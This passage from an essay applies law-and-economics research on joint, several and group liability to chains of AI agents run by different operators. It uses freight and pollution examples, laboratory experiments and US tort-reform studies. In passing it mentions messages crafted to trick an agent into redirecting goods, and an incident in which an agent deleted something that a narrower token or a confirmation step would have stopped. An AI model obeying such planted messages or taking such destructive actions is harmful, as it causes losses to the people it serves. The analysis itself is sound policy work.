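Rasmusen proved that such a lottery makes efficient effort an equilibrium if the members have enough to lose or dislike risk enough. He also proved that if any budget-balancing contract can do this, the massacre contract can, because it gives a slacker the greatest possible chance of the worst result.

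In this model, output falls only if somebody slacks, so nobody is punished when the contract works. The freight chain fails 1% of the time even when all three operators take care, and a massacre contract would then punish two careful operators. Rasmusen accepts that the massacre contract's advantage might well disappear once luck affects output. Renegotiation is a problem here too, because before the draw every member would rather cancel the lottery. He proposes holding the draw immediately and automatically, because the winners will refuse to cancel it afterwards.

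Joint liability without a right of contribution is somewhat like the scapegoat contract, because the victim can pick one operator to pay the whole loss. If each of three operators thinks it has a one-in-three chance of being picked, its average bill is the same as under an equal split, so only fear of the larger bill can make it more careful. A small developer might feel that fear strongly, but a large company that handles thousands of such claims has little reason to. Victims also choose defendants for their money rather than at random.

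### When a court can see who was careless

All of these schemes assume that nobody can observe effort. If a court can tell who took care, it can charge only those who didn't, and the difficulty mostly goes away. The economic argument for negligence with several wrongdoers goes back to William Landes and Richard Posner's 1980 analysis.

Suppose A, B and C are jointly liable for negligence and only B skips care. The chain now fails 6% of the time, and B owes the full $90,000 when it does, so B's expected bill is $5,400. Care would have cost B $2,000 and reduced that bill to zero, so B will be careful if the other operators are.

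The three operators can't all be careless in equilibrium either. Their combined expected bill would be 16% of $90,000, or $14,400. However they divided it, at least one operator would owe $4,800 or more and would do better to spend $2,000 on care and owe nothing. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) gives the general form of this argument. If careless conduct left every wrongdoer better off at once, it would also be worth its cost to society, and the court should not have called it careless.

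Several liability can undermine this. In Kornhauser and Revesz's version, a careless party owes only the share of the damage attributable to its own activity. The victim bears the share attributable to careful parties, which owe nothing. If a court attributed a third of the freight loss to each agent, a careless B would owe $30,000 after a failure. Its expected bill would be 6% of that, or $1,800, and skipping care would leave it $200 better off.

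That result holds only if the court divides the loss by causation. American juries usually assign percentages of fault, and an operator that took proper care should get 0%. If only B is at fault, it owes the whole loss under either rule. The case for joint liability under negligence is therefore weaker than in Kornhauser and Revesz's model, at least when everyone can pay.

Negligence also depends on the court getting the facts right. The court may miss some lapses, but if it never blames a careful operator by mistake, a lone lapse by B is still unprofitable as long as the court detects at least 37% of such lapses, since 0.37 × $5,400 is about $2,000. That leaves a good deal of room for error, but the detection rate could easily fall below 37% in a chain that keeps no record of its handoffs.

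### Strict liability and the shared landfill

Strict liability doesn't require the court to judge anyone's care. Kornhauser and Revesz analysed it with a model of two firms, called Row and Column, that dump hazardous waste in the same landfill. If the waste leaks, each extra tonne does more damage than the one before, and each firm pays in proportion to the amount it dumped.

To put invented numbers on this, let the damage in thousands of dollars be the square of the total tonnage. If each firm dumps 10 tonnes, the damage is $400,000 and each pays half. Column now considers dumping an eleventh tonne:

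| | Both dump 10 tonnes | Column dumps 11 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total damage | $400,000 | $441,000 | $41,000 |
| Column pays | $200,000 | $231,000 | $31,000 |
| Row pays | $200,000 | $210,000 | $10,000 |

Column will dump the extra tonne if doing so is worth more than $31,000 to the firm, even though the tonne does $41,000 of damage. Row reasons the same way, so both dump too much. Paying in proportion to waste is still better than an equal split, under which Column would bear only $20,500 of the increase.

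As in the freight example, joint liability doesn't change these incentives if both firms can pay and contribution brings each back to its own share. Strict joint liability therefore wouldn't make the operators in a chain of solvent companies more careful than strict several liability would.

Proportional shares fail because one firm's waste makes the other's more harmful. If every tonne did the same damage regardless of what else was in the landfill, each firm would pay for exactly what it had added. The freight example avoids this problem because each lapse adds 5 percentage points whatever the others do. In many real chains, though, lapses will interact.

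### Charging each party for all the harm it adds

Two rules make each party face the full consequences of its own lapse, and both do it by giving up exact division.

Kathleen Segerson proposed the first remedy in 1988, for pollution whose source is unknown. When fertiliser from many farms runs into one river, a regulator can measure the pollution in the river but not how much came from each farm. Under her scheme, which economists call an ambient tax, the regulator charges every polluter when the measured pollution is above a target and pays every polluter when it is below. If each polluter's rate equals the whole harm done by an extra unit of pollution, each faces the full cost of its own pollution.

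The full-harm rule applies the same idea to accidents. A, B and C each pay $90,000 after a failure, so a lapse by one of them adds 0.05 × $90,000 = $4,500 to that operator's expected payments, which equals the expected harm the lapse adds. A fine of $45,000 each would also secure care that costs $2,000, but it would fail if care cost $3,000, even though the care would still be worth taking. Whoever set the smaller fine would therefore need to know the cost of care. With a fine of $90,000, operators take care when it costs less than $4,500 and skip it when it costs more, so the court doesn't need to know the cost.

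The drawback is that operators pay more than the harm they cause. When all three are careful, the chain fails 1% of the time, and together they pay $270,000 for each failure. Their expected payments total $2,700 per job for $900 of expected harm, so some useful operators might withdraw. If the victim received all the money, they would profit by $180,000 from each failure. A regulator could instead keep the excess and return it as a fixed credit of $600 per operator for every job. Expected net payments would then equal the expected harm of $900. Operators would still have the same incentive to take care, because they would receive the credit whether or not the chain failed.

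The problem is harder if the three operators act together. Each lapse then costs the group 0.05 × $270,000 = $13,500, so they would be willing to spend up to that much to prevent $4,500 of harm. A group that acts as one company should pay $90,000 in total, while operators that act separately should pay $90,000 each. Millock and Salanié show in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate* that a regulator using ambient taxes is severely constrained when it doesn't know which kind of group it faces. If the regulator can pay to monitor individual polluters, the best policy in their model offers a low ambient tax to cooperative groups and an individual tax to the others. Delegation chains probably include both kinds, since some operators have close contracts with each other and others have never heard of each other.

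Miceli and Segerson (1991), in *Joint liability in torts*, proposed the marginal-harm rule, under which each party pays for the damage it added. In the landfill with 10 tonnes from each firm, Column's waste raised the damage from $100,000 to $400,000, so Column owes $300,000. Row owes the same, so together they pay $600,000 for $400,000 of damage. An eleventh tonne from Column would add $41,000 of damage and raise Column's bill by the same amount. According to Kornhauser and Revesz, the rule gives firms the right incentives in deciding how much care to take and whether to enter the business.

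In the freight example, an operator who lapses alone expects to pay $4,500, as under the full-harm rule. If all three lapse and the chain fails, each pays 5/16 of the loss, or $28,125. The three payments total $84,375, less than the loss, because the operators don't pay for the 1% risk that would have existed anyway. Difference rewards in training use the same calculation, and both require knowing how likely the failure would have been if a given party had behaved differently.

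This is how the main rules look to B when A and C are careful. B compares the increase with the $2,000 cost of care.

| Rule | B's expected bill with care | B's expected bill without care | Increase | Total expected payments if all take care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, equal shares | $300 | $1,800 | $1,500 | $900 |
| Negligence, joint liability | $0 | $5,400 | $5,400 | $0 |
| Full-harm rule | $900 | $5,400 | $4,500 | $2,700 |
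| Marginal-harm rule | $0 | $4,500 | $4,500 | $0 |

The extra $900 under negligence could lead operators to overspend on care if a court sets the standard too high. Suppose a court requires care that costs $5,000 but prevents only $4,500 of harm. Operators will spend the $5,000 to avoid an expected bill of $5,400. Under the marginal-harm rule, they would skip the precaution and pay for the harm.

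The full-harm rule requires the least information, because the court only needs to know how large the harm was and who was in the chain. This is a large advantage when a chain has poor records, so the practical evidence on group penalties is worth examining closely.

### Group penalties in the laboratory

That evidence comes from people, not AI systems. Since the late 1990s, economists have paid volunteers to play polluters whose individual emissions nobody can measure.

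Spraggon (2002), in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, tested four group penalties. Some followed Holmstrom's all-or-nothing contract, which has several equilibria, and others followed Segerson's tax, which has one. He found that group penalties can bring a group close to its target, even when chance affects the outcome. None of the four made individuals comply, and people who made the socially best choice sometimes paid heavy fines because of what others did.

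In the tax experiment described in Spraggon (2007), *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, six players each chose a number representing emissions in each of 25 rounds. In groups of equal players, the number ran from 0 to 100, and a player's private earnings were highest at 100. The target for the group's total was 150. Each player lost 0.3 for every unit above the target and gained 0.3 for every unit below it. Each unit also did 0.3 of social harm, so this was a full-harm rule with a credit. A selfish player earned the most by choosing 25, whatever the others chose, and six choices of 25 add up to the target.

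In unequal groups, three "large" players should have chosen 50 and three "small" players 0. Spraggon also varied what the players knew about each other. "Efficiency" here is the group's actual improvement over unregulated pollution as a share of the possible improvement.

| Players | What they knew about the others | Average group total (target 150) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Number and earnings | 158.4 | 96.3% |
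| Equal | Number only | 174.5 | 86.9% |
| Equal | Nothing | 150.8 | 89.2% |
| Unequal | Number and earnings | 170.5 | 85.1% |
| Unequal | Number only | 174.7 | 82.4% |
| Unequal | Nothing | 196.6 | 79.7% |

An unregulated group would have reached 600, so the tax had a very large effect in every case. But each row covers only three groups, and the fully informed players came from a different university, so small differences between rows mean little.

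Total emissions for the groups in the third row almost exactly hit the target, but these groups achieved only 89% of the possible improvement because some players cut their emissions too much and others too little. Among the fully informed unequal groups, large players gave up profitable emissions by choosing 35 on average when they should have chosen 50, while small players chose 22 when they should have chosen 0. Large players earned about 7 Canadian dollars each and small players about 14, on top of the $5 that everyone received for turning up. When players knew nothing about each other, large players were bankrupt for 40 of their 225 turns.

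Similarly, an operator in a delegation chain that takes more care than it needs to could make up for one that takes none, so the chain's overall failure rate would look fine.

Cochard, Ziegelmeyer and My (2004) also found total pollution close to the social optimum in almost all of their conditions, but individual compliance in none. When players knew less about each other's profits, they came closer to the best choice in this study but lost efficiency in Spraggon's. It is therefore an open question whether operators in a chain should know each other's costs.

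People do seem to make some of the selfish calculations the theory assumes. Spraggon (2002) analysed individual choices in these experiments and classed 66.7% of players as maximising their own earnings, 27.8% as following some other preference and 5.6% as choosing at random.

The experiments differ on which penalty works best. In *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments* (Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas, 2005), the players themselves suffered from the pollution. A tax on each player's inputs and an ambient tax without a subsidy were both very efficient and reliable, and a group fine was fairly efficient. But an ambient tax that also paid the group for staying below its target, like Segerson's, left society worse off than no regulation.

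The subsidy may be the cause, because it rewards a group for cutting too far. In Spraggon's equal groups, each player would have earned 50 if all six had chosen 0, compared with 13.75 at the target. Players who also dislike the pollution have a further reason to cut together. This is the same problem of operators acting as a group, and it is a reason not to return money to a chain as a bonus for few failures. A fixed credit per job avoids the problem only if the penalty for failure isn't so large that the group overreacts to it.

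Camacho-Cuena and Requate (2012), in *The regulation of non-point source pollution and risk preferences*, found that players did too little to reduce pollution under collective and random fines, and did even less as they gained experience. *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy*, which also compares collective fines, random fines and a tax with a subsidy, reports that players made the efficient choice more often under the tax with a subsidy than under the fines, with a slight tendency to cut pollution too much.

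### Coffee-mill managers and the two equilibria

Most players in such experiments are students. Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, also recruited 32 managers of Costa Rican coffee mills, which pollute rivers with the water they use to wash the fruit. The managers played in pairs that needed to cut pollution by 4 units in total, and each player chose to cut 0, 1, 2 or 3. If a pair fell short, the players split a fine of 34 in one version of the game, while in the other a randomly chosen player paid all of it. The random version resembles the scapegoat contract, except that the other player didn't receive the fine.

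In the efficient equilibrium, both players cut 2 units and earn 74 each. They earn 47 each in another equilibrium, where both cut 1 unit. A player who expects the other to cut 1 unit would have to cut 3 to meet the target, and would then earn only 14.

The managers played under the collective fine first, and between 12.5% and 37.5% of pairs reached the efficient result in each of the five rounds. They then played under the random fine, and between 50% and 69% did. Practice probably explains the improvement, because a group of students who played in the opposite order also did better under their second fine. Between 31% and 37.5% of the student pairs reached the efficient result under the random fine, and between 50% and 62.5% did under the collective fine.

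Students mostly cut too little, while managers cut too much about as often as too little. Every manager who paid a random fine cut more in later rounds, but only about half of the fined students did, and many of those soon went back to cutting less. Experiments on students may therefore understate how strongly businesses respond to a penalty.

In these games a pair learned the result of its choices every round. A careful freight chain fails once in 100 jobs, and even a careless one about once in six, so operators would get much less practice. With two players, each could also work out from the result what the other had done, which operators in a longer chain couldn't do.

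Communication can help players reach the better equilibrium. Sarr (2013) found that free discussion did so under an ambient tax that capped how much each polluter could owe. When talking was optional and players had to pay for it, they chose not to talk. Without a cap, talking could instead lead a group to cut emissions too much. *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) found that two kinds of ambient tax brought emissions close to the social optimum when players couldn't communicate.

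### Using the group's result to start an investigation

A regulator can also respond to a bad group result by inspecting individuals and fining only those who broke the rules, so that careful members aren't charged for what others did. In theory, a threat to inspect everyone whenever total pollution is too high can deter all the polluters, so the regulator rarely has to inspect. But inspections cost money, and the regulator may not want to pay for them after a bad result.

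*Efficacité des instruments économiques dans le cadre de la pollution d'origine agricole* (Spaeter-Loehrer, 2008) reports a laboratory test in which one participant played the regulator. When the regulator had to keep to its announced inspection probabilities, checking total pollution first brought the group almost to the social optimum. When the regulator could change its mind, the check helped much less than theory predicted, and could have done harm if it had been expensive.

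The equivalent for a delegation chain would be a rule that any serious failure leads to an audit of every operator's logs. The experiment suggests making the audit automatic, for instance by writing it into the operators' contracts or insurance policies, so that nobody can decide after a failure that it isn't worth the cost.

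## Does it matter whether one careful party is enough or all must be careful?

In the freight example, each lapse adds 5 percentage points to the chance of failure, whatever the other operators do. That assumption partly explains why an equal split made all three careless. If lapses combine differently, an equal split of the same $90,000 loss can make the operators careful.

### Three ways lapses can combine

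Suppose the chain still fails 1% of the time if A, B and C all take care, and 16% of the time if none of them does. What happens in between depends on what can go wrong:

- On 15% of jobs the customer's order contains a wrong product description, and a check by any one of the three agents would catch it. One careful operator is enough. Economists call this kind of care *substitutes*, because one operator's care can replace another's.
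- On 15% of jobs a thief sends messages designed to trick an agent into redirecting the goods, and one unprotected agent is enough to let the thief in. All three operators must be careful. Their care is then *complements*, because each operator's care is worth more when the others are careful too.
- Each agent makes its own kind of mistake, and makes it on an extra 5% of jobs if its operator skips care. Each lapse adds its own harm, so care is *separable*. This is the original example.

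| Operators who skip care | Substitutes | Complements | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One | 1% | 16% | 6% |
| Two | 1% | 16% | 11% |
| Three | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Under strict liability with equal shares, each operator pays $30,000 after a failure. In the separable case, as before, nobody takes care.

In the substitutes case, if A and B skip care, C can cut the chance of failure from 16% to 1%. Care costs C $2,000 and saves it an expected 0.15 × $30,000 = $4,500, so C checks the order and the others leave it to C. This is also the cheapest outcome for society. Care and expected harm total $2,900, compared with $6,900 if all three check.

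Each operator would rather another did the checking. If they can't agree on who does it, each may skip checks in the hope that another operator does them. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each checks a third of jobs, so about 30% of jobs go unchecked and the chain fails 5.4% of the time.

In the complements case, an operator whose partners are careful would add $4,500 to its own expected bill by skipping care, so all three being careful is an equilibrium. *The O ring theory*, which models firms in which every task has to go right, makes a similar point. If the whole team pays whenever anyone shirks, a shirker can't rely on the others' work to avoid the penalty. But an operator that expects one of the others to be careless has no reason to spend anything on care. All three can end up careless, although each would be better off if they were all careful. The coffee-mill managers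 faced the same problem.

It isn't always obvious whether a chain is a case of substitutes or complements. The PocketOS deletion looks like substitutes, because any one of a narrower token, a working guardrail or a confirmation step would have stopped it. But a second check is a poor substitute for the first if the second agent never sees the source documents. A chain in which every step has to go right is a case of complements only if a single lapse is likely to cause the failure by itself. It isn't one if each careless agent independently spoils 5% of jobs, because three of them then spoil about 14%, which is nearly the sum of the three.

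### What each careless party should pay

*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) models these cases with two parties, a and b. Each spends money on care, and the more it spends, the less likely a court is to find it at fault. The court doesn't see the spending, so it may find a party that took proper care at fault or clear a careless one.

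The model has four levels of expected harm. H is the harm when neither party is at fault, H_a when only a is, H_b when only b is, and H_ab when both are. One number then separates the three cases:

Δ_ab = H_ab + H − H_a − H_b

It is the extra harm that two lapses do together, beyond the sum of what each does alone. Care is substitutes if Δ_ab is positive, complements if it is negative and separable if it is zero. (The working paper prints a minus sign before the H. This makes no difference to its comparison of legal rules, which sets H to zero.)

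A lapse by party a adds H_a − H if party b is not at fault and H_ab − H_b if b is. If b is at fault with probability p_b, a's lapse adds (H_a − H) + p_b × Δ_ab on average. So when b is likely to lapse, a should take more care if the two parties' care are substitutes and less if they are complements.

The efficient rule is the marginal-harm rule, which charges each party exactly the harm its lapse added. To compare the ordinary rules, suppose two lapses together do $90,000 of harm, H is zero, and A is rich. Under joint liability, the victim collects the full $90,000 from A.

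| | Substitutes | Separable | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one lapse alone | $20,000 | $45,000 | $80,000 |
| Harm from two lapses | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| What each should pay if both are at fault | $70,000 | $45,000 | $10,000 |
| What each pays under several liability | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| What A and B pay under joint liability | $90,000 and $0 | $90,000 and $0 | $90,000 and $0 |

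The amounts are invented, but the pattern is the paper's. Several liability produces too little care when the parties' precautions are substitutes, the right amount when they are separable, and too much when they are complements. With substitutes, either party could have prevented $70,000 of harm but pays only $45,000. With complements, each still pays $45,000 but could have prevented only $10,000, because the other's lapse would still have caused $80,000 of harm.

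An equal split failed in the freight example but works in the separable column, because there only the parties at fault share the penalty. If only one party is at fault, it pays for all the harm it did.

In all three columns, joint liability gives A too much reason to take care and B too little. A pays for B's lapse as well as its own, while B pays only when it alone is at fault. B is undercharged most with substitutes ($70,000), and A is overcharged most with complements ($80,000).

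This doesn't always make several liability the better rule. In the extreme case of substitutes, one lapse alone does no harm, so A's lapse adds the full $90,000 whenever B has lapsed too. Joint liability charges A exactly that amount. It leaves B with no reason to take care, but B doesn't need to check if A can do it more cheaply. Carvell and colleagues accept that limiting joint liability could lead to more accidents if large organisations are efficient at taking care. They conclude that joint liability does worse than several liability when the two parties are alike and their care is complementary, even though several liability already produces too much care in that case.

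### When nobody can tell whose error it was

The 1948 California case *Summers v. Tice* shows how the model treats a harm that can't be traced to one party. Two hunters fired in the same direction and a shot hit a third hunter in the eye, but nobody could tell which of the two had fired it.

Suppose two careless hunters each have a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone, and each wound does $10,000 of harm. Each hunter then adds $1,000 of expected harm. If each pays $5,000 when one shot hits and $10,000 when both do, his expected bill is also $1,000, because exactly one shot hits 18% of the time ($900) and both hit 1% of the time ($100). An equal split therefore gives the right incentive, even if no one can tell whose shot hit.

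The same would hold for two careless operators whose agents could each have introduced the same error. But this result depends on the second wound doing as much harm as the first. If two wounds together did $40,000 of harm, each hunter should pay $30,000 when both shots hit, but an equal split would make each pay only $20,000.

### Does the rich party really pay for both?

These results depend on two assumptions about courts. The first is that courts judge care imperfectly. Landes and Posner showed that if courts judged it perfectly and everyone knew the standard, joint liability for negligence would make all parties careful. Carvell and colleagues reply that cases with several negligent parties would then hardly exist, when in fact such cases are common. In the 75 largest US counties in 1992, 55% of suits over unsafe premises, defective products and miscellaneous accidental injuries named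 more than one defendant. That is only weak evidence for their point, since claimants often sue companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong.

The other assumption is that A can't easily recover half the money from B. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, point out that if contribution claims (suits to recover another party's share) cost nothing, the parties would settle the bill efficiently among themselves and limiting joint liability would have no effect. In practice, A has to find B, sue and prove that B was at fault. The harder that is, the better the model fits. It could be very hard in a delegation chain where A has never heard of C.

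### Accidental deaths after states limited joint liability

In the model, limiting joint liability can raise or lower the number of accidents, so Carvell and colleagues looked at what happened in the United States. Most states limited joint liability between 1981 and 2004, usually by keeping it only for defendants whose share of the fault exceeded a threshold, often 50%. Most of these reforms took effect between 1985 and 1992. The estimates below come from the results section of the 2009 working paper, not the version published in 2012.

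The researchers took accidental deaths from all US death certificates for those years, an average of about 97,000 a year. They excluded car accidents, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. Falls were the largest group of the remaining deaths, at about a quarter, followed by suffocations, drownings and fires.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a state's death rate after its reform with the change over the same years in states without a new reform. They allowed each state its own average death rate and its own steady upward or downward trend. They also adjusted for age, race, income, unemployment, alcohol consumption and hospital beds.

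Limiting joint liability reduced the death rate by 2.8%, give or take about two percentage points. If every state had adopted the reform, about 1,400 fewer people would have died each year. Controlling for other changes states made to tort law around the same time raised the estimate to 3.4%. The models in the next table include those controls.

| Deaths (excluding overdoses, and car accidents except in the last row) | Change after the reform | Standard error, in percentage points |
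|---|---|---|
| All ages | −3.4% | 0.9 |
| Outside hospitals | −4.4% | 1.8 |
| Ages 0 to 5 | −6.2% | 3.1 |
| Ages 6 to 17 | −2.9% | 3.7 |
| Ages 18 to 64 | −1.2% | 1.4 |
| Ages 65 and over | −4.9% | 1.4 |
| Car accidents, all ages | +2.2% | 1.6 |

The fall in deaths outside hospitals suggests that the reform prevented accidents, since better treatment of the injured would have reduced deaths mainly inside hospitals. The pattern by age suggests that people such as landlords took more care to prevent falls. Employers don't seem to have changed much, perhaps because workers' compensation and safety regulation already governed what they did.

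Carvell and colleagues also found no significant change in death rates in the two years before a reform, so the reforms don't seem to have followed a fall that was already under way. The effect grew with time, from 2.1% for reforms up to two years old to 4.6% for those more than five years old, which makes sense if people needed time to learn about the new rule.

The researchers also checked for an effect on car accidents and overdoses, where they expected none. They found none, which is fairly convincing for car accidents but means little for overdoses. The standard error for overdoses was between 8 and 10 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed an effect several times larger than 3%.

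A different reform provides better support. Many states began to subtract a victim's insurance payouts from the damages, which reduces what the injurer owes without making anyone else in the accident owe more. Accidental deaths then rose by about 4.5%. They fell when states instead changed who paid the damages. Both results are what we would expect if liability affects care.

That still doesn't establish who became more careful, or whether the extra care was worth its cost. Poorer defendants may have taken more care because they could no longer leave a rich one to pay the damages. The result would also fit the complements case, in which both parties take too much care under several liability. Or wealthy defendants may have reduced their own liability by bringing the others into court. Even a defendant with no money would rather not be sued, so this could make poorer parties more careful too.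 In the abstract of the published version, Carvell and colleagues put more emphasis on such judgment-proof parties, arguing that the reform can make them more careful.

### Why an earlier study found no effect

*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) used much the same data and method for 1981 to 2000. In its main model, limiting joint liability was associated with a statistically insignificant 2.1% rise in accidental deaths.

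The studies differed in two important ways. First, Rubin and Shepherd left out car accidents but kept overdoses. Overdose deaths rose steeply after 1992, while the other deaths that Carvell and colleagues studied kept falling. Tort law had little to do with the rise, so including overdoses adds a large, irrelevant increase to the death rate. Carvell and colleagues consider this the most important reason for the disagreement.

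Second, Rubin and Shepherd assumed in their main model that death rates in all states would have followed the same path, apart from the factors they controlled for. If deaths were already falling more slowly in the states that limited joint liability, the reform would look harmful even if it did nothing. When Rubin and Shepherd gave each state its own trend, the estimate became a 1.4% fall, with a standard error of 1.2 points. This is still not significant, but it is statistically compatible with the 2.8% fall that Carvell and colleagues found.

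The two studies therefore disagree less than their main results suggest. Carvell and colleagues' choices seem better, especially leaving out deaths that seldom lead to lawsuits. But the effect is not very secure, because its sign depends on how trends are treated, and they made their choices knowing what Rubin and Shepherd had found. They also used a corrected database of state laws and four more years of deaths, so the handling of overdoses and trends may not explain the whole difference between the studies.

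Rubin and Shepherd also offer explanations for a fall in deaths that don't require injurers to be more careful. Lower liability costs can make medicines, safety equipment and medical services cheaper, so people buy more of them. People who expect less compensation may also look after themselves better. These explanations could apply to Carvell and colleagues' estimate too, but the insurance reform also lowered liability costs and deaths rose after it, which is evidence against these explanations.

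### Doctors, hospitals and births

Currie and MacLeod's study of births has a cleaner measure of care. If a doctor and a nurse both make mistakes during a birth, joint liability lets the patient collect all the damages from the hospital, which is liable for the nurse's mistakes and usually has more money than the doctor. The doctor can also end up paying for the hospital's mistakes. Currie and MacLeod model the doctor's expected liability as a weighted average of the cost of the doctor's own errors and the cost of the hospital's. Limiting joint liability puts more weight on the doctor's own errors, so doctors should become more careful.

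Currie and Macleod tested this on US birth certificates from 1989 to 2001. Limiting joint liability reduced caesarean sections by about 7% and preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, by about 13%. Caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce liability without shifting it to anyone, raised caesareans by about 5% and preventable complications by about 6%. Neither kind of reform affected complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a breech birth. These figures come from the working paper version of their study, which was published in 2008.

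One strength of this study is that several of the legal changes came from courts striking down reforms as unconstitutional. Illinois and Ohio both passed packages of reforms that courts overturned about two years later. Judges ruling on a state constitution are unlikely to have been reacting to trends in childbirth.

The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a similar result by Iizuka, who used hospital records from 1994 to 2007 and found fewer preventable complications after states limited joint liability. By contrast, Yang, Studdert and Subramanian, in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, followed millions of births from 1991 to 2002 and found no association between liability pressure and four adverse birth outcomes.

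Yang and colleagues measured liability pressure partly by the price of malpractice insurance. Currie and MacLeod argue that this price has little influence on a doctor's behaviour, because insurers set it for a whole specialty in an area, so careful doctors pay as much as careless ones. They also found no effect on Apgar scores, a quick measure of a newborn's condition. Both studies can be right if liability changes how doctors handle a birth but has little effect on the baby's health.

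A doctor and a hospital resemble a small operator and a large one in the same chain. If the comparison holds, joint liability that falls mainly on the large operator may leave the small one too careless. But doctors have a reputation to lose, and their names go into a national database when an insurer pays a claim. A small software company that can close and reopen under another name has less to fear.

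### When later operators can see earlier care

So far each party has had to guess what the others would do. In a chain, operators work in order, and an operator may be able to see whether the earlier ones were careful. Eyal Winter analysed teams that work in order in *Optimal incentives for sequential production processes* (2006). In his model, each member sees what the earlier ones did, and the project succeeds only if every task does, so the members' care is complementary. Winter's members earn a bonus for success, but the arithmetic is the same if they pay a penalty for failure.

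Suppose three operators work in sequence and a failed job costs $10,000. Care costs each operator $2,000. A careful operator's task always succeeds, a careless one's succeeds half the time, and the job fails if any task fails. How much of the loss must each operator bear for care to be worthwhile?

If the first two operators were careful, the last one raises the chance of failure from zero to 50% by skipping care. The last operator therefore needs a share of at least $4,000, since 0.5 × $4,000 = $2,000.

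If an earlier operator has skipped care, the last operator can only reduce the chance of failure from 75% to 50%. That is worth 0.25 × $4,000 = $1,000 to it, so it skips care too. The second operator knows that if it lapses, the last one will too, and the job will fail 75% of the time. A share of $2,667 is therefore enough to deter it. A lapse by the first operator leads the other two to lapse as well, and the job then fails 87.5% of the time.

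| Operator | What follows if it skips care | Chance of failure | Smallest share of the loss that secures care |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Both later operators skip care | 87.5% | $2,286 |
| Second | The last operator skips care | 75% | $2,667 |
| Last | No other operator reacts | 50% | $4,000 |

In general, if care costs c, a careless task succeeds with probability α and there are n members, member i needs a payment of c / (1 − α^(n − i + 1)). The exponent is the number of members who will be careless if member i is. It is largest for the first member, who therefore needs the smallest payment. Georgiadis, in *Multi-Agent Models of Moral Hazard*, derives the same payments for two members but reverses the inequality, so that the first member needs more. If P(k) is the chance of success with k careful members, the first needs c / (P(2) − P(0)) and the second c / (P(2) − P(1)). Since P(1) is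 larger than P(0), the first payment has the larger denominator and is therefore smaller.

Letting operators see earlier care also reduces the total penalties needed. The three shares in the table add up to about $8,950, so the operators could split the $10,000 loss exactly and all take care. If none of them could see the others' care, each would need a share of $4,000, for a total of $12,000, which is more than the loss. Even then, it would still be an equilibrium for all three to be careless. To rule that out, one operator would have to face a penalty of $16,000, another $8,000 and the third $4,000, or $28,000 altogether.

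Roland Strausz proved a broader version of this in *Efficiency in sequential partnerships* (1999). He showed that an exact division, which Holmstrom had ruled out, can produce efficient effort when later members have information about what earlier members did, even if they couldn't prove it to a court. An earlier version of the paper, *Moral Hazard in Sequential Teams*, found that imperfect information is enough. Winter's *Co-location and Incentives* (2006) similarly found that an employer can gain from letting colleagues see each other's effort, for instance by moving them from private offices into a shared room.

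Winter's result also affects how to arrange a chain. His 2024 lecture slides explain that the member who can take care with the least effort should go last, because the last position needs the strongest incentive. Tasks where a lapse does the most damage should also go late, since nobody afterwards can react to what the last members do. In a delegation chain, the work may run in the reverse order of delegation. If C looks up the tariff codes, B then completes the papers and A releases the shipment, A acts last although it received the order first, so it would need the largest share of the penalty.

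None of this works when one member's care substitutes for another's. Winter gives an example in which the chance of success is zero if nobody takes care, 1/3 if one member does, 1/2 if two do and 7/12 if all three do. The third member's care adds only 1/12, so that member needs a reward of 12 times the cost of care. The first member needs just as much. If that member slacks, the others have more reason to work, so the slacker loses very little. The order no longer matters and all three need the same reward. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2008) likewise found that treating identical agents equally is best when their contributions are substitutes or independent. Lülfesmann's *Team Production, Sequential Investments, and Stochastic Payoffs* reaches a related conclusion for two parties who invest in sequence: the best contract is a simple option if their investments are substitutes, and pay that rises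 steadily with the result if they are complements.

Applying Winter's result to AI agents requires some caution, because the first operator is careful only if it expects its own lapse to make the others give up. A later agent that notices a lapse might instead repair the work or reject the task, as A2A allows. Repair would limit the damage, but it would also make the operators' care substitutes, since early operators could rely on later ones to fix their mistakes. And a client that uses A2A may know little about how much care went into the work it receives.

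## What happens when part of the chain cannot pay?

The comparison of joint and several liability for A, B and C assumed that all three could pay. If C can't, joint liability makes A and B cover C's share. This can make them more careful, but if either of them can't afford the larger bill, it may stop taking care too.

### Why a company with few assets takes less care

A company can't lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that an injurer with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 bill as if it were $30,000, so it will take too little care and may start activities it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm. One of his examples is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm, because it can lose only $100 million.

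The problem is smaller under negligence. Suppose B alone has to pay for a failure in the freight chain, up to the full $90,000, and the other operators are careful. Under strict liability, care lowers B's chance of paying by 5 percentage points, so B spends $2,000 on care only if it has at least $40,000 to lose. Under negligence, care removes a 6% chance of paying, so having about $33,300 to lose is enough. A company with $35,000 would therefore take care under negligence but not under strict liability.

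Delegation chains could easily include operators that are judgment-proof (too poor to pay damages), because a small firm or a person with little money can run an agent that handles valuable goods. Even a rich supplier can limit what it owes by contract. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that under their 2025 terms for business customers, OpenAI and Anthropic owe no more than a year's fees, with some exceptions. A customer that pays $5,000 a year might therefore recover only $5,000 of a $90,000 loss. The cap doesn't bind a stranger whom the agent harms, because the stranger never agreed to it.

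### If C has no money

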